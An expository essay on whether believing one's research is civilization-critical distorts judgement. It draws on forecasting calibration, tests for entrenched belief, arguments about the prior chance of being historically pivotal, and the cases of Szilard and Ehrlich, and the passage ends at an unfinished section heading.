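# Does believing one's work is world-critical harm judgement? Grandiosity and entrenched belief among researchers on civilization-scale risks

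## What the question means and how it can be tested

Some researchers think the problems they work on could decide whether civilization survives. Nuclear physicists have thought this about the bomb, climate scientists about warming, and virologists about pandemics. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, think the same about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

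A *world-critical belief* is the belief that one's own work, or one's field, could decide whether civilization survives or flourishes. The question is whether holding such a belief makes a researcher's judgement worse. Some critics of the AI industry are suspicious of such beliefs. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. Such complaints imply a charge of *grandiosity*, a belief in one's own importance that exceeds what the evidence supports. The word is used here to describe a belief, not to diagnose a person. Someone who thinks their work could avert a catastrophe is not grandiose if they are right.

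### Three claims that can come apart

"Harms judgement" covers at least three claims. The first is that people who believe their work is world-critical assign less accurate probabilities to events. The second is that they listen less well to objections, and the third is that their audience may stop believing them.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the rest. A climate modeller might publish every assumption, pay critics to attack the model, revise it each year, and still assign 90% probability to outcomes that happen 60% of the time. A virologist might refuse to read her opponents and still give good probabilities because she relies on sound historical frequencies. An AI researcher with accurate estimates may sound so self-important that nobody acts on them, while people listen to a calmer colleague whose estimates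 are bad.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score means more accurate forecasts.

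Suppose a researcher gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, and sixty of them happen. The researcher scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on each of the sixty and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of the other forty, for an average of 0.33, where lower is better. A colleague who gives every event a 60% chance scores 0.16 on each of the sixty and 0.36 on each of the forty, for an average of 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would average 0.25, which is still better than the confident researcher's score.

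*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits the score into two parts. The calibration part is the squared distance between the forecast and how often the events happened, here (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The remaining 0.24 is called refinement. It measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast, and a forecaster can lower it only by knowing something that tells those events apart. In the paper's example, it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% each day has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25, but is useless. One who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones has poor calibration and a score of about 0.06. Similarly, a group of researchers on catastrophic risk could give probabilities that are inflated or too cautious and still know far more than well-calibrated outsiders.

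A single event provides little evidence of anyone's calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. If AI solves one by then, the first group's Brier score on that question, where lower is better, will be 0.04 and the second group's 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.66 and 0.09. Either way, the better score could reflect insight or luck. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because someone who said 5% outscores someone who said 50% for as long as extinction doesn't happen, and if it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

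Usable records therefore come from shorter-range questions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments on such questions that the research arm of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015, using the Brier rule to pick the winners. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments of this kind. A *domain expert* has specialist knowledge of the risk. Neither group is a perfect standard for judging the other. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the superforecasters in a 2022 survey lacked expertise in AI, and that their predictions about the growth of the computing power used to train it have already proved wrong.

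### Openness and entrenchment

*Openness to criticism* is the willingness to seek, hear, fairly weigh and act on objections. Institutions can try to supply some of this from outside the individual. A *red team* is a group assigned to find the faults in a plan, estimate or argument. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on the tests in advance. They often look first for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

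*Entrenchment* means changing one's mind less than the evidence warrants by one's own standards. Two researchers who disagree about how much a new result should count may therefore change their minds by different amounts without either being entrenched. Possible causes of entrenchment include inattention and motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered partly by the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

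Entrenchment can be measured without knowing the right answer. Someone who expects next month's evidence to lift their estimate from 60% to 70% should already be at 70%, so a rational person cannot predict the direction of their own next change of mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test by fitting a line to many pairs of earlier and later beliefs, Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε, where b is the earlier belief, Δb the change and ε the leftover noise. Under rational updating the slope β₁ is zero, and a positive slope indicates entrenchment. If people who start at 80% drift to 85%, and people who start at 20% drift to 15%, the slope is about 0.17. The paper tested AI language models, not people. It found positive slopes across forecasting questions, disputes about values and reviews of academic papers. Where the right answers later became known, larger slopes went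 with less accurate forecasts.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) pairs the first test with a second, which compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief, and uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the probability the person assigns. For a rational person, movement and the drop in uncertainty are equal on average. If someone goes from 50% to 90% in four steps of ten points, movement is 0.04, while uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. Over many such series, movement smaller than the drop in uncertainty points to entrenchment, and larger movement points to over-reaction.

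Neither method can establish from a single belief that a person's judgement is impaired. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a small survey that illustrates the difficulty. They ran it at a Harvard talk presenting the case, from a book by Soares, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of the fifteen attendees who knew a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. The eight may have been entrenched, or they may simply have heard the arguments before and already taken them into account. Across all 89 respondents, the starting estimate did not significantly predict who changed their estimate, which is close to the pattern that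 rational updating would produce. This is a weak test, because the survey covered a single evening and used answer bins up to twenty points wide.

### Credibility and trustworthiness

Opinion surveys measure researchers' *credibility*, meaning how far others believe them, rather than their *trustworthiness*, meaning how far others should believe them. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people to rate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. The average was 3.62 on a five-point scale, with competence rated highest (4.02) and openness lowest (3.33). Only 42% thought that scientists pay attention to others' views. Cologna and colleagues add that trust is not always warranted.

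Confidence makes a speaker believable even to young children, according to *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, although the match between a speaker's confidence and accuracy is a more reliable sign. So a researcher who says 90% where 60% would be right might gain credibility from the error, at least until the outcomes are known. Losing credibility is also not always harmful. Trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, as a lecturer said in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*. The public therefore gets something right when it discounts a researcher whose forecasts are poor.

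### Why a correlation would not settle it

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk judge it differently from others in their field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the safety group had only about ten people, mostly from a single fellowship, and only a tenth of those invited replied. But a gap of this size is unsurprising, and there are at least three possible explanations for it.

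People who already see great danger may choose the field (selection), in which case they would have given much the same answers in another profession. Believing that their work is critical may also change how they reason (causation), though not necessarily for the worse, since high stakes can make people check their work. Or they may know more than the others do (accuracy). Field's data are consistent with this last explanation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. However, being familiar with these ideas doesn't make someone right, and people who are already worried are more likely to read about them.

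Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, had the same problem with an older set of public predictions. The median prediction from researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, was eighteen years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Grace tried to distinguish the possible explanations by looking at how the predictions were distributed. If AGI researchers were over-optimistic about their own project, all their dates should be earlier by some fraction. If people who expected AGI soon were more likely to work on it, the group's predictions should resemble the earliest ones in the wider field. If AGI researchers had more expertise, their predictions might span a narrower range, or there might be some dates that none of them predicted. But all these explanations would produce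 similar curves, and all roughly fitted the data.

AI Impacts, which published her analysis, instead used the gap to estimate how large the selection bias could be. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the difference between the groups' dates, about two decades, as a rough upper limit on the bias, because few other factors would push the dates the opposite way. The comparison rested on 13 AGI researchers and 16 others in AI. Events since then have fit the early dates better than the late ones. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. This strengthens the case that the early dates were accurate, but it does not rule out selection, since people who enter a field because they are optimistic about it can turn out to be right.

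Selection alone can produce very large gaps in estimates of AI risk. Before Soares spoke, the median member of his Harvard audience put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI account for some of the difference, but the arguments made that evening can't explain any of it. The researchers' 5% isn't a neutral baseline either. As Kestin and Soares observe, people who choose a career in building AI may lean towards thinking it safe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives a median of 9% for researchers who had thought a lot about extinction risk and 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

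### The test nobody has run

A clean experiment would take several hundred equally knowledgeable young researchers and randomly assign which of them come to believe that civilization depends on their work. Both groups would then do equally hard research for some years, with the same pay and colleagues. The experimenters would score the researchers' forecasts once the outcomes were known, record their responses to objections that independent judges had already rated as sound or unsound, and ask strangers how much they believed each researcher.

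No one appears to have run such an experiment. Experimenters cannot randomly assign a sincere conviction, trying to do so would mean deceiving people about the stakes of their own careers, and many of the relevant fields are small. A weaker design would follow people from before they choose a field. If selection explains the gap, it should exist at the start and stay about the same size. A gap that widens after entry suggests causation, but it could also reflect accuracy, because people learn on the job. Only their later forecasting scores could distinguish between these two explanations.

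The closest studies of this kind follow musicians. *Follow your heart or your head?* (Dobrow Riza and Heller, 2014) tracked 450 amateur high-school players for eleven years and measured their sense of calling, a consuming and meaningful passion for the domain. Those with a stronger early calling later rated their own ability higher but did not win more awards in competitions. *Listen to your heart?* (Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas, 2012) found over seven years that players with a stronger calling said they were more willing to ignore a trusted mentor's discouraging career advice. A smaller study of 131 business students gave the same result. Critics would expect both the inflated self-assessment and the willingness to dismiss advice. But a calling to music differs from a belief about the fate of civilization, and people who overrate their own playing may still forecast world events well. Ignoring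 a mentor's career advice also differs from ignoring evidence, and can be sensible for someone who cares more about music than income.

Besides these proxies, evidence comes from forecasting records and from case histories in physics, climate science, virology and AI. Forecasting records provide objective scores, but mostly on short-range questions. Only the case histories show people who strongly believe their work is world-critical facing real critics with something at stake. But these cases get attention because something went wrong, or nearly did, and the people who recount them already know which objections turned out to be sound.

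## When belief in one's own importance is warranted

A researcher who thinks "my work is world-critical" is making four claims: that the danger is real, that people can avert it, that this line of work would avert it, and that the researcher's own contribution changes the result. Each claim depends on the ones before it but can be false even if they are true. An asteroid on course for Earth is a real danger even if nobody can deflect it. If people can deflect it, a particular laboratory's deflector may still fail, or may work just as well without the laboratory's most famous engineer.

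Because the claims build on one another, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance that the danger is real, a 50% chance that people can avert it if so, a 10% chance that her approach would work, and a 1% chance that its success would depend on her. The chance that she personally averts the catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 6,700. If new evidence made her certain that the danger is real, that chance would rise only to 1 in 2,000.

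Most of what alarms people is evidence about the danger, which does little to show that any one person's work is important. When hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, they gave outsiders some reason to think that the danger is real and worth trying to reduce, but no reason to think that any particular signatory's research helps. MacAskill (2020) makes a similar point about whole periods of history in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* If the risk of extinction were high but nobody could lower it, that fact would have no bearing on what anyone should do. Opportunities to lower the risk also differ from person to person. Even if this were the best moment in history to protect the future, a farmer in the rural Central African Republic would have no way to use it.

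### Mattering in expectation

MacAskill measures influence by how much good a person can do *in expectation* with a given amount of resources, weighting the value of each possible result by its probability. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they kept quiet. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as highly influential.

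Work can have great expected value even if it will almost certainly not decide the outcome. A researcher with a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people saves 800,000 lives in expectation, but there is a 99.99% chance that her work makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. Whether anyone should act on such small chances is a separate question. The researcher may be right to call this the most valuable work she could do. But if she says the outcome depends on her, she is ignoring the odds, and her belief is grandiose even though the danger is real.

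### The argument from prior probability

Few people can be among the most influential in history, so anyone who claims to be one of them needs strong evidence. MacAskill applies this reasoning to everyone alive today, examining the claim that we are among, say, the million most influential people who will ever live, in a civilization that settles other stars.

The argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which at a billion people per century makes 10,000 trillion people. If people settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, the total would be a trillion trillion.

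The next premise is a rule for setting a *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should start by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. The prior chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people out of a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, it is still one in a hundred million.

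Evidence can raise a low probability, so the third premise concerns the strength of the evidence. In a milder case, the prior is one in a million and the evidence is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, the *Bayes factor*, so odds of 1 to 999,999 become 1,000 to 999,999, a probability of about one in a thousand. The probability stays low because many people who are not pivotal have the same evidence. If exactly one person in a million is pivotal and has the evidence, and one in every thousand of the others has it too, then about 1,000 of the 1,001 people with the evidence are not pivotal.

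Raising the probability that this century is pivotal from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for a pivotal century rests mostly on informal arguments about future events, and he doubts any such argument could be strong enough.

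*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, estimates the Bayes factor from history. Suppose that in one of the past hundred centuries, people would have had strong-seeming evidence that their own time was the most influential. Then such evidence turns up at least 1% of the time when the claim is false, and the Bayes factor cannot exceed 100. One century in a hundred is probably too few, since the candidates include the beginnings of several world religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and both world wars. The Chinese statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

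The last premise is that the conclusion is suspicious as well as unlikely. Any sequence dealt from a shuffled pack of cards had a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but an ordinary-looking one gives no reason to doubt the shuffle. If the cards come out in perfect order, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. MacAskill expects mistakes in this direction because present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people who want the world to take extinction seriously, himself included, have a motive to find the risk high.

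In the 2019 post he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted that the range felt made up. His estimate is far above one in a hundred million because the present is unusual in ways that anyone can check. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, in 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like this must be temporary. While it lasts, people work through possible inventions quickly and are more likely to reach a critical one.

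### Objections to the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to how MacAskill states the claim that this century is pivotal. MacAskill assumes that civilization survives and spreads through the galaxy. But many people who call this century pivotal do so because civilization might not survive it. If they knew that civilization would survive, they would see no urgency in reducing the risk.

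Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. When survival is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption sets the prior chance of being among the million most influential at E(1/N), the expected value of one divided by the number. This can be far larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the expected number, because E(1/N) depends mostly on the short possible futures and E(N) on the huge ones. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, so the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

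Mogensen also finds a tension between this argument and another of MacAskill's, that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing. The second argument implies that people today are more influential than everyone before them. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under the self-sampling rule, the prior for being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill accepts the implication based on fairly ordinary historical evidence, such as the fact that educated Europeans in 1600 believed witches could summon storms. If such evidence is enough to overcome that prior, informal arguments can be stronger evidence than he allows elsewhere.

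Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, rejected the uniform prior in a reply to the 2019 post. He thinks the probability should fall over time, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values would prevent any later century from being the decisive one. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord would rather count by people than by years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he prefers.

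MacAskill replied that Ord's answer depends on when the counting starts, since starting at the dawn of civilization gives a very different value of n from starting at the origin of mammals. He added that, under the same rule, the first person who ever lived would give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the total population is unknown or where one event rules out later ones. Ord also thought the uniform prior leads to too strong a conclusion, because it makes extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence.

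Another reply in the same discussion, *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, suggests that it should not matter whether living early is treated as part of the prior or as evidence. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ people will live. Everyone agrees that a random one of them has a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being among the ten billion most influential. They disagree about how much this chance rises once we learn that the person is one of the first hundred billion. It could rise as high as one in ten, if all the most influential people are in that early group.

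Most of this dispute is about how important particular times are, and settling it in Ord's favour would do little to show that an individual researcher is important. His 5% is the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, which helps to establish that the danger is real. Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 allows for a million pivotal people. By the same calculation, someone who claims to be one of the hundred most influential people starts with a prior probability of about 1 in 770 million.

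### Leverage and the comparison group

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a person's prior probability of being solely responsible for the fate of a crowd should shrink in proportion to the crowd's size, because only a few people can ever be in that position for the same crowd. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. The proposal was a response to a puzzle in which a stranger offers to save an astronomical number of lives for five dollars.

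Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, applies the penalty to humanity. He supposes that about 100 billion people have lived on Earth and that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. On these figures, the prior chance of being one of the few on whom all of it depends is around 10⁻⁶⁸. He thinks ordinary experience easily overcomes these odds, because people who look around a room see things that only early inhabitants of Earth would see. He considers it a small further step to believe that one is also among the perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to a project that actually saves the future, and says that the experience of donating to a charity that works on risks to that future can supply the evidence.

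This uses evidence about the situation as if it were evidence about the contribution. Ten thousand out of 100 billion is one in ten million, which is far larger than 10⁻⁶⁸ but still small. Making a donation is good evidence that someone is a donor, but it is hardly any evidence that the project will succeed, which the description also requires.

Yudkowsky is more convincing about the opposite mistake, which is to doubt one's own importance whatever the evidence. Suppose a researcher counts herself among the many people who are deluded about their importance, as some would advise. If she then treats each new piece of evidence as possibly more delusion, nothing can convince her that her work is important, even if it is. Her doubt is then a kind of entrenched belief too. In Yudkowsky's example, a "Muggle" still doubts a stranger's power to save a huge number of people after the stranger has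 torn open the sky.

A researcher's chance of being exceptionally important depends on the group she is compared with, and choosing that group is known as the reference-class problem. A person picked at random from the eight billion alive has a 1 in 8 billion chance of being the one who matters most. A researcher picked at random from a thousand in a field that is going to solve the problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the most important contribution. Hardly any of the people who were sure they would save the world did so. The same researcher could belong to all these groups, and no formula picks the right one. But comparing her with "a field that is going to solve the problem" assumes that the danger is real and the approach works, and comparing her with "deluded people" assumes that she is wrong, so neither comparison can be used to test those assumptions.

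Evidence supports a belief in one's own importance to the extent that people who were mistaken would be less likely to have it. Strong conviction and years of sacrifice are poor evidence because mistaken people can have them too, especially as people with a calling tend to overrate their own ability. A laboratory measurement or a record of successful forecasts is better evidence because people who are wrong have more trouble producing one.

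MacAskill has since changed his mind, partly on evidence of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had compared the predictions of general scepticism about special times with those of detailed reasoning about how things work. He judged that the detailed reasoning had better predicted the COVID pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. The comparison was informal, and he said that superforecasters do not share many of his current views. It is still better evidence than conviction, because the predictions could have failed.

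It is evidence about AI and the pace of change, not about anyone's personal importance. On that subject, MacAskill recalled attending seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and expecting them to have little impact. He now thinks the work enormously influenced how people discuss AI. So a small group can change a debate even when a sensible participant doesn't expect it to. It is harder to establish whether the group also reduced the danger.

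### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had a strong sense of mission before he had any evidence for it. He later recalled telling a friend in Berlin in 1932 that if he wanted to do something to save mankind, he would go into nuclear physics. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard soon saw a way to do it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the neutrons would multiply, and the reaction could release energy on an industrial scale or in a bomb. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

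Nobody knew of such an element. Szilard spent several years looking, and his candidates, including beryllium and indium, failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin obtained the results showing that neutrons split uranium. When Szilard heard the news in January 1939, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. By March he and Walter Zinn had detected neutrons coming from split uranium at Columbia University, and a group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot found the same thing at about the same time. That summer he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

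Szilard was right about the danger, years before almost everyone else. His record on the other claims is more mixed. He urged physicists to keep their neutron measurements secret, but Joliot's group published theirs. He then pressed for an American bomb as protection against a German one, but Germany never came close to building one. Even his part in the American project may not have been decisive. The government first responded to Einstein's letter with a committee and $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In July 1945, seventy scientists on the project signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms, but it had no effect.

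### Ehrlich and the famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne. It opens by saying that the battle to feed humanity is over and that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone starts. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill many people that decade, but far fewer than the book predicted. Farmers in Asia adopted high-yielding wheat and rice, and world food production grew faster than population. The world's population has grown from 3.5 billion when the book came out to more than eight billion now. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) contrasts Ehrlich's warnings with the very low birth rates and shrinking workforces that now worry governments in China, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe.

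The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

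The bet between Ehrlich and Simon on metal prices is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Metal prices swing widely, and when the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900, Ehrlich would have won more often than not. He later said metal prices were of marginal environmental importance. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide levels. Simon refused because the trends did not measure human welfare directly. They never agreed on a test that would settle their disagreement.

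Ehrlich defended *The Population Bomb* for the rest of his life. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argue that its basic message had become even more important than it was forty years earlier. He also maintained that the book's scenarios were meant to help readers think about the future, not to predict it, and that better crops had only postponed the crisis. Some of this is reasonable, because climate change and the loss of species gave him new grounds for concern, and someone who finds new evidence for a conclusion can rationally keep it when the old evidence fails. But the book stated its forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s outright, separately from the scenarios. Nor could Ehrlich say that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had written that no programme could. Such a clear failure should have lowered his confidence in his forecasting, but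 he wrote as if it hardly had. That looks like entrenchment, although nobody can measure it without a record of his probabilities.

### What an observer could have seen

An observer at the start would have learned little from comparing the two men's manner. Both were urgent and certain of the stakes, and both bypassed their colleagues to reach the public or the government. Expert opinion would have misled the observer, since Rutherford disagreed with Szilard, while many specialists in 1968 also feared large famines. A sceptic who relied only on the low prior would have dismissed both men and been badly wrong about Szilard.

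The form of the claims was more informative. Szilard claimed that a bomb was possible if an element released enough neutrons, a condition that any well-equipped laboratory could test. Ehrlich combined a well-supported claim that population was growing fast with a much weaker claim that food production could not keep up. India's record wheat harvest in the spring of 1968, just as his book appeared, was already evidence against the weaker claim. An observer could have asked Ehrlich how large a harvest would change his mind.

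By the end of 1938 an observer could also have seen that Szilard accepted bad news. He had looked for the element, failed to find it and told the Admiralty so, even though this meant giving up the idea that might have made him one of the most important people alive. Nobody could have known in 1934 whether a suitable element existed. If uranium had released no spare neutrons, Szilard would have reasoned just as well, but his secret patent would have described something impossible and he would now be obscure.

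## What high stakes justify: acting on weak evidence

Early in 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi how likely it was that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility, then put it at 10% when Rabi pressed him. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

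The three men could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do. Evidence should determine how likely we think a danger is, but the right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. So a researcher who takes drastic steps against an unlikely danger may be reasoning well, and her critics cannot infer from those steps that she thinks the danger is likely.

### Inductive risk

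Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must consider the consequences of mistakes themselves. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

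In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis often bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A chemist who calls a batch of alcohol safe or unsafe applies one standard to every use. If she instead reports a 5% chance that it is contaminated, a hospital can throw it away and a paint factory can use it.

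Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right probability, and so has made a value judgement anyway. That is not very convincing, because someone can be 70% confident of rain without first deciding whether 70% is the correct figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to report their results. An adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely", for instance, has to consider which error would do more harm.

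Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives a better answer to Jeffrey by looking at the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. Toxicologists who test whether a chemical causes cancer compare dosed animals with undosed ones and must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards, and a lax one does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Scientists make similar choices when they classify unclear data and pick background assumptions. The people who receive the final probability usually don't hear about these choices, so they cannot weigh the risks themselves.

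Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, because when scientists report a probability instead of a verdict, readers can decide for themselves whether it is high enough to act on. Scientists who follow it should also state which errors they took more care to avoid.

High stakes are still not evidence. Douglas accepts a point made by Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. Suppose a chemical would harm millions of people if it caused cancer. That is a reason to test more animals, but it doesn't make the chemical any more likely to cause cancer.

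### When to act

The stakes should affect how probable a danger must be before a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of L if it is. If the danger has probability p, the precaution averts a loss of p × L on average. So it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L, the cost divided by the loss averted.

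Suppose strengthening a dam would cost $10 million and its collapse would do $1 billion of damage. The work is justified if the chance of collapse is above a threshold of $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. An engineer who puts the chance at 3% should recommend the work, even though she is 97% sure the dam would hold without it. If the work would prevent only half of all collapses, the threshold doubles to 2%. The cost should include any harm the work does. The rule assumes that the city must decide now. If a cheap inspection next month would show whether the dam is sound, waiting may be better.

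Now suppose that a larger town lies below the dam, so that a collapse would do $10 billion of damage. The threshold falls to 0.1%, but the chance of collapse is still 3%, because the size of the town doesn't affect the condition of the dam. It would be a mistake to raise the estimated chance of collapse because the loss would be larger.

Suppose a sounder dam has a 0.2% chance of collapse, with $1 billion at stake. Strengthening it would avert $2 million of damage on average, which does not justify spending $10 million. But if worry about the town raises the engineer's estimate to 2%, the city will calculate an average saving of $20 million and approve the work. The harm to the town is then counted twice, once in the loss and once in the probability. If she does this with every dam, she will be badly calibrated, and the city will spend money on sound dams that it could have spent on weak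 ones. Experts can also err in the other direction, as when climate scientists give cautious estimates for fear of raising a false alarm. An engineer who believes the chance is 0.2% but reports 2% to get the work approved is exaggerating to persuade, which is different from misjudging the risk.

When the possible loss is the end of civilization, C/L becomes so small that almost any probability seems to justify action. The rule then gives little guidance, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. It can also justify opposite actions. In 1942 it could justify building an atomic bomb as fast as possible, because there was a small chance that Germany would build one, or not building it at all, because there was a small chance that it would destroy the world.

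### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

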